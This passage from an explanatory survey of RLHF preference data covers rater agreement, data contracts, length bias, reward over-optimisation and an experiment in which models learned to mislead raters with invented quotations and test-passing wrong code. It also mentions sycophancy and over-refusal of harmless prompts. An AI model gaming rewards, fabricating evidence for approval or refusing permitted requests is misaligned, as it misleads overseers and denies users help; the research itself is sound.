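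Instructions to raters about code have similar effects. For a later dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA asked raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established styles. A reward model trained only on these judgements picked the correct program just 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model did poorly because the raters considered style, while JudgeBench counts only correctness. The judgements may still be useful, since software teams care about readable code.

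Developers also decide when a model should refuse. Meta told its safety raters to choose the safest answer, and it discarded any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In one experiment, the researchers held the helpfulness data fixed and increased the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. But the model more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Such refusals occurred on only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, so they barely affected the average helpfulness score.

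### Costs, contracts and a claim about openness

Developers usually buy comparisons from companies such as Scale AI. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor refine the instructions during the first weeks, and the buyer throws out more of the early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the model should be visibly improving. If the buyer's training system isn't ready, raters keep comparing answers from a model the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that they never use to train a final model.

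Outsiders can only estimate what Meta paid for its preference data. The Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 2* corrected its estimate by a factor of two because the original figure was based on the number of prompts instead of comparisons.

New customers may also have trouble getting data at all. Vendors have too few skilled raters and tend to favour large or famous buyers, and customers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Many newcomers avoid the process by using AI-labelled preferences or a ready-made reward model.

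Standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data. This helps explain why, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has fully open human preference data published with the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases.

One of those releases comes close to disproving Lambert's claim. With *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA published the comparisons, the raters' written reasons, the filtering rules, the training settings and a finished model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. It also published the rating guide, though with only four of its examples. Anyone can therefore study NVIDIA's preference training in detail. But that training started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already been trained on comparisons that Meta has kept private, so the claim holds only if it covers all the human preferences that shaped a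 model and not just the last stage of training.

### How much NVIDIA's raters agreed

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people judged most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw judgements scored 0.489, which is usually considered moderate agreement.

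The researchers then kept the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2 points. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so they would drop the pair. This step removed 10% of the pairs and raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero, another 22%, raised agreement to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

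The higher figures describe the filtered data, and removing disagreements automatically raises the score, so these figures don't measure how well people agree. Some of the discarded judgements were surely careless, but others may have come from people who wanted different things from an answer.

HelpSteer3-Preference is much larger, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They judged answers from 17 models to prompts from real users. They could search the internet but not use language models. NVIDIA set extra requirements for specialist subjects. The agreement figures again come from filtered data.

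| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | Extra requirement for raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering experience | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three parts, and a company called Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. Scale AI's raters usually called one answer clearly better, while Translated's gave cautious judgements much more often. Wang and colleagues suggest the companies may have trained their raters differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers.

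The reward model trained on the English data was more sensitive to answer length than the one trained on the multilingual data. The researchers tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with versions containing a deliberate error and varies the style of both. When both answers were short, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual model.

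The multilingual model was also more accurate on RM-Bench overall, at 82.4% against 79.9% for the English model. Yet when NVIDIA used each reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English model and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The English model's sensitivity to length may have contributed to the larger gain, but it was also better at picking correct answers on JudgeBench (73.7% against 69.4%), so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra gain came from longer answers.

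## The length experiments: how much of a preference gain is longer answers

Language models usually write longer answers after preference training. This makes a higher win rate hard to interpret, as with the Arena Hard gain from NVIDIA's English reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to measure how much of the improvement came from length. They applied PPO to 7B Llama models that had already gone through SFT, using three sets of preference data:

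- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A model wrote them under prompts that asked for helpful or unhelpful replies, so no person judged them.

### Comparing answers of equal length

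Suppose short answers earn a reward of 0 and long answers a reward of 1, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises by 0.6, even though answers of any given length score no higher than before. To detect this, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the average reward rose within each group.

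They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content altogether:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer earns 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1, regardless of content. As a further check, the researchers took eight answers from the SFT model and picked the longest. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by OpenAI models.

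| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarding only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers, though this estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share of the gain that remained when comparing answers of equal length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

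The run that rewarded only length won about as often as ordinary PPO, which suggests that the reward models added little that these judges valued beyond what rewarding length alone achieved. Training on length must also have changed something besides length, because on WebGPT the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the WebGPT win rate was 53%.

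None of these numbers directly measures quality. The reward comes from the reward model whose length bias is in question, the judges may also favour longer answers, and no one checked whether the longer answers were more often correct. The published samples show both improvement and added length. When asked what a strong magnet can separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long and partly wrong explanation. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model gave a paragraph that began with muscle control and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice.

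### How a slight bias in the data becomes a strong one

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer matched the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet the reward models' scores were closely tied to length, with an average correlation among eight answers to the same prompt of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model matched the raters' labels 61.5% of the time, only about 6 points better than always picking the longer answer.

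Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking the reward model's confidence on each training pair. The model never became confident on most pairs. Where it did, raters had mostly preferred the longer answer. Its most confident mistakes mostly came from scoring the longer answer higher. Length is easy to learn, while raters' other reasons for a choice may differ from pair to pair.

Penalising length during PPO, or skipping updates on very long answers, made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did. They were still longer than the SFT model's, and some of these runs failed to raise the reward. Changing the data worked better on Stack. Removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones produced a model whose answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO. The judges preferred it to the ordinary PPO model in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the same balancing left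 the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only to 0.62.

DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. But preference training does not always lengthen answers. A reward model trained on harmlessness judgements gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers, probably because a brief refusal is usually harmless, and PPO against this model did not make answers longer.

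### The reward keeps rising after quality has peaked

A reward model that slightly over-rewards length does little harm at first, because training also improves the qualities it rewards correctly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as training continues. Since human judgements are expensive, the researchers used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of the labels. They then trained a 1.2B language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

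The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}\big]}$$

The distance $d$ is how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, numbers chosen only for illustration:

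| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The peak is where the slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, equals zero, so $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. By a distance of 12.2, the model has lost everything it gained. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, so at 12.2 it would be about 2.7 times as high as at the peak, and a developer watching only the proxy would see steady progress. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. If $\beta$ falls to 0.3 in this example, the peak moves to a distance of 10.3 and rises to 3.1.

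Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to the reward model losing accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data, a weakness that Meta's researchers later warned about. They give the example of answer length, because in other InstructGPT experiments they had seen models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Random errors in the proxy would slow the rise in gold score, but in their analysis would not make it fall on their own.

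A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the first example, four stages of length 2 would give $4 \times 1.45 = 5.8$, compared with 1.35 for one stage of length 8. The paper did not test the two assumptions behind this estimate, that each new reward model works as well as the last and that the distances add up.

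DPO has no separate reward model to overfit, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that training can exploit.

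More preference data also allows more training before the peak, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70B gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. When data is the limit, doubling $M$ from 150,000 to 300,000 adds only about 3% to the gain. The law assumes that all comparisons are collected in advance, so it leaves out the benefit of judging the newest model's answers.

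In both experiments a gold model replaces the human raters, so any bias it has counts as true preference. A riddle from Gao and colleagues' paper illustrates the problem: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 1,000 answers described a tornado and scored −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

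### Win rates with length held equal

Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Its designers did not correct for length at first because human raters also favoured longer answers, but developers then started to compete on the benchmark. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own answers by definition. It scored 22.9% when asked to be concise while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

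Their correction fits a regression to the judge's past choices. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

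The model term is the overall difference between the two models. The length term depends on the difference in length, divided by its usual spread $s$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, going from twice the baseline's length to three times adds less than the first doubling. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for another. After fitting all three terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

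Suppose $\phi = 1$ and the instruction term is zero. Model A is no better than the baseline, but its answers are one $s$ longer. Its length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, so its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%. Removing the length term gives a corrected win rate of 50%. Model B has a model term of 0.5, but its answers are one $s$ shorter than the baseline's. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.5 - 0.76)$, or 43%, but its corrected win rate is 62%, which puts it ahead of Model A.

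On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while a DPO-trained model from Snorkel, whose answers were longer than the baseline's, fell 8. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement could be chance ($p = 0.07$). Chatbot Arena's operators later introduced their own style correction.

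The regression does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's longer answers win because they include something the user needs, the length term can absorb part of that advantage, which the correction then removes. The concise version of GPT-4 Turbo still scored below 50% after correction, which could mean that the correction was incomplete or that the short answers left something out. The correction can also be gamed by truncating weaker answers. When the researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and kept only the strongest ones whole, an early version of the correction attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

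### Structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, but reward models also respond to others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one pair, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

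The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred lists, so they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. Reward models and people chose the flattering answer about equally often, but often on different pairs, so they disagreed on about 40% of them. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

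The reward models' training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models tended to score them higher (+0.36). As with length, the models had amplified a weak pattern in the data. But the rewrites were designed to add style without substance, and real answers with more structure or technical vocabulary may also contain more substance.

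Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not been overvaluing those two features compared with people, so the extra pairs pushed them too far against them. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed both the improvement and the damage. The test covered only single English questions, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation.

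### Inspecting the data before training

According to *DCRM* (2025), models generally learn the differences between chosen and rejected answers in proportion to how often those differences appear in the preference pairs. A developer who knew which features separate the two could correct the data before training on it. The harm from misleading patterns also depends on the task. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data. The higher share often made models worse, but not always. DPO held up relatively well on mathematics, and SFT did better on tasks with long and complex context.

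Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for such features without having to guess them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. A statistical test then identifies the concepts that differ most between chosen and rejected answers, and the developer decides which of them the model should not learn. The paper compares four ways to keep a concept out:

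- **Filtering** removes the examples, or parts of them, that teach the concept.
- **Inoculation prompting** asks for the concept in the training prompt. If the prompt already asks for a list, the model has less reason to learn that lists are good everywhere. The developer drops the request when people use the model.
- **Activation steering** shifts the model's internal activity towards the concept during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn it.
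- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward: $r' = r - \lambda s$.

Suppose reward shaping subtracts $\lambda$ times an answer's list score from its reward. An answer with lists has a reward of 3.0 and a list score of 2, while a plain answer has a reward of 2.6 and a list score of 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward for the answer with lists drops to 2.0, so the plain answer ranks higher. Too large a $\lambda$ would also penalize lists that make an answer clearer, as the extra training pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* probably did.

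To test the methods, the researchers changed the training data for 5% of prompts so that Llama 3.1 8B learned traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. All four methods reduced the traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer. The researchers also found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, encouraged flattery and made the model easier to jailbreak (trick into breaking its safety rules) than it had been after SFT. An overall win rate would be unlikely to reveal the weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

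### When the longer answer is the more complete one

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert objects to separating style from usefulness, because the way an answer presents information affects what a reader gets from it. He argues that a model that is simply more fun to use already provides value. Good style doesn't have to mean longer answers, and he attributes the popularity of Meta's Llama 3 chat models partly to their being more succinct and clever than their rivals.

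Lambert prints two answers by Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" After SFT, the model wrote four paragraphs. After DPO, it wrote a much longer answer with headings and lists, even though its developers had used a form of DPO that corrects for length. Lambert considers the information similar, but only the longer answer explains that the method infers a reward from pairwise comparisons, which is central to how RLHF works. The longer answer also lists applications in robotics, games and recommendation systems, which the user had not asked for.

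Lambert agrees that many developers went too far. In 2023 and 2024, papers claimed that models with 7 billion parameters could beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but few people used those models because they did not perform as well outside the test. He also quotes Alibaba's early Qwen team, which found that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. His example of a good balance is Starling Beta, from March 2024, which rose 10 places on Chatbot Arena after preference training. Its answers became longer, and Lambert believes the extra text helped the voters. The votes show that people liked the longer answers, but seeing what people could do with those answers would be stronger evidence that the extra text helped.

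A longer answer is more complete if the user needs the extra text, such as the warning in the sales-report example. Whether text is padding depends on the reader, since a beginner may need a definition that a specialist skips. A length penalty can't separate padding from needed text because it lowers the score by the same amount for a warning as for a summary of equal length.

Lambert notes that people judging quickly may find a longer answer more thorough or trustworthy, so a model can raise its win rate by looking thorough, whether or not the added text is correct.

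## An experiment in which raters approved more wrong answers after RLHF

In the length experiments, nobody checked whether the longer answers that judges preferred were more often correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used only tasks with known answers, so they could check whether the answers people approved were correct. They applied RLHF to two 7B models and paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. Raters approved more of the answers given after RLHF, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

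### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model picked one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

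The researchers trained the models with PPO, using three rewards that stood in for human judgement:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model that learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about such questions.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model that learned from 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.
- **Programming:** a fixed rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem.

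The programming rule imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between two raters.

For the main test, 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage on screen. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could only skim or search. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model had written an answer. The researchers had already dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model or tested programs carelessly.

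### Approval rose while correctness stood still

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row is the raters' false-positive rate. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each column. Both reading columns start from the same model, so the gap between 41.0% and 46.7% roughly shows how much the rate varies with the questions and raters. The increases after training are three to four times as large as that gap.

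With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their error rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, while their approval rate rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, this implies that raters also rejected more correct answers, about 5 more in every 100 answers they judged.

Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the column, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

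As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, but their approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this reward did nothing to improve the arguments, so raters often marked themselves as unsure. A developer who compared models by approval alone would have chosen the RLHF models, whose accuracy had barely improved.

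### How the wrong answers got through

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for a wrong choice often had obvious flaws. Some defended one choice but ended up supporting the other, and some cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. For a question about funding open-access journals, the model made up quotations with figures for the economic benefits, and a rater accepted the wrong answer because of those figures. Other arguments quoted real sentences selectively, which is harder to catch because the words appear in the passage.

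Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Wrong programs from after RLHF could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even when they did worse on the full set of APPS tests. In one case, a rater rejected an earlier program that passed 58.3% of the full set and approved a later one that passed only 26.8%. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on simple tests, the kind that training had rewarded the model for passing.

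The experiment with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* showed that confident wording can hide errors too. The same researchers measured how much each kind of error lowers an answer's overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group scored the texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misreadings of the source text lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

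When the researchers told models to sound unsure, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers. The researchers' own check found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. They acted as the experts for this check, which they admit is not an unbiased standard. Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score, but that alone doesn't establish whether confidence raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident.

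### The reward model never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect in the two reading results. They found that the reward model received the question, the choices and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a correct argument from a plausible but wrong one. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores an answer together with the full prompt.

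The language model also lacked information, because the training code cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut passages did not contain enough information to determine the correct answer. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and argue persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code with the general reward, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

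They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, changed the reward model's prompt and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Another run kept the newer model and the new prompts but again left out the text missing from the original passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts must account for the end of the decline. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run contradicts that claim.

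The critics did not repeat the test with human raters, and they retrained only the version with the general reward. Their repaired model was right more often, but its remaining wrong answers may have been more convincing than before. For programming, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They did not retrain that model, so nobody knows how much these limits mattered. The programming result is also weaker evidence about preference data, because its reward was a rule designed to imitate raters rather than learned from their choices.

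Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because people who judge long answers in practice also work with limited information. They added that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never explains the limits. An appendix to that paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but the main text describes the whole procedure as standard RLHF.

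The reply makes sense if the experiment simulates very weak supervision, but it does not justify the claim about standard practice. The raters' verdicts are still good evidence that a model trained to sound right can fool careful people who are short of time, but only weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training produces such a model. The 24-point increases probably overestimate the effect of ordinary training. Even the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

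### What a rater's approval can reward

The size of that incentive depends on how well raters can check. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

If $t$ and $f$ stay fixed, each extra point of correctness raises approval by $t - f$ points. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers. A 10-point gain in correctness then raises approval by 5 points if they also approve 30% of wrong answers, but by only 1 point if they approve 70% of them. A model can also gain approval by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$. When half its answers are wrong, a 10-point rise in $f$ adds 5 points of approval, however well raters could check answers initially.

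Approval therefore tracks correctness only as far as raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. As tasks come to require more time and information than raters have, $f$ should move closer to $t$, and a model should learn less about correctness from preference data. This is a prediction based on experiments with small models from 2023.

Better checking can lower $f$ again, but more recent studies suggest that expertise helps only partly. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. If a rating without an objection counts as approved, they approved 90% of the correct ratings ($t = 0.90$) and 56% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.56$). Noticing an error also did not always change an expert's own rating. Experts revised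 their ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and in 17% of cases without one.

An expert's exact field also matters. Experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) deferred to the model's answer significantly more often when a question was close to their speciality than when it was within it. A developer who hires a biologist to judge every biology question may therefore get less checking than expected. Surface features also sway evaluators. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

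In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The researchers concluded that it is hard to give judges meaningful help when they know the system is usually right but sometimes wrong.

Extra time doesn't help raters if what they see lacks the evidence they need. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) asked ten volunteers to decide, from text alone, whether a model had followed instructions about how to work. The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant responses, and the volunteers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.13). The test was small and deliberately hard, but a rater who judged the sales-report answers without reading the code would face the same problem.

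These newer studies measure how many errors people miss, but none compares a model before and after preference training. They therefore don't show whether training a current model on those people's choices would make it produce more errors of the kind they miss.

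## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: what preference training adds to benchmark scores

The Allen Institute for AI publishes benchmark scores after each stage of post-training, so outsiders can see which scores change during preference training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) reports using the same sequence on the institute's own base models. The main model in that paper, OLMo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

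GPT-4o rated most of the answers for Tülu 3's preference pairs. For OLMo 3, the developers mostly paired a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. People did not judge the pairs in either project, so the scores below measure the effect of preference training but not of human preference data.

### Scores after each stage

Each cell gives the score after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. MATH and AIME 2025 contain competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and PopQA contains questions about little-known people and things. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length. Test settings differ between the models, so only the changes within a cell are comparable.

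| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 405B | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 | – |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | – | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 |
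| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 30.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |

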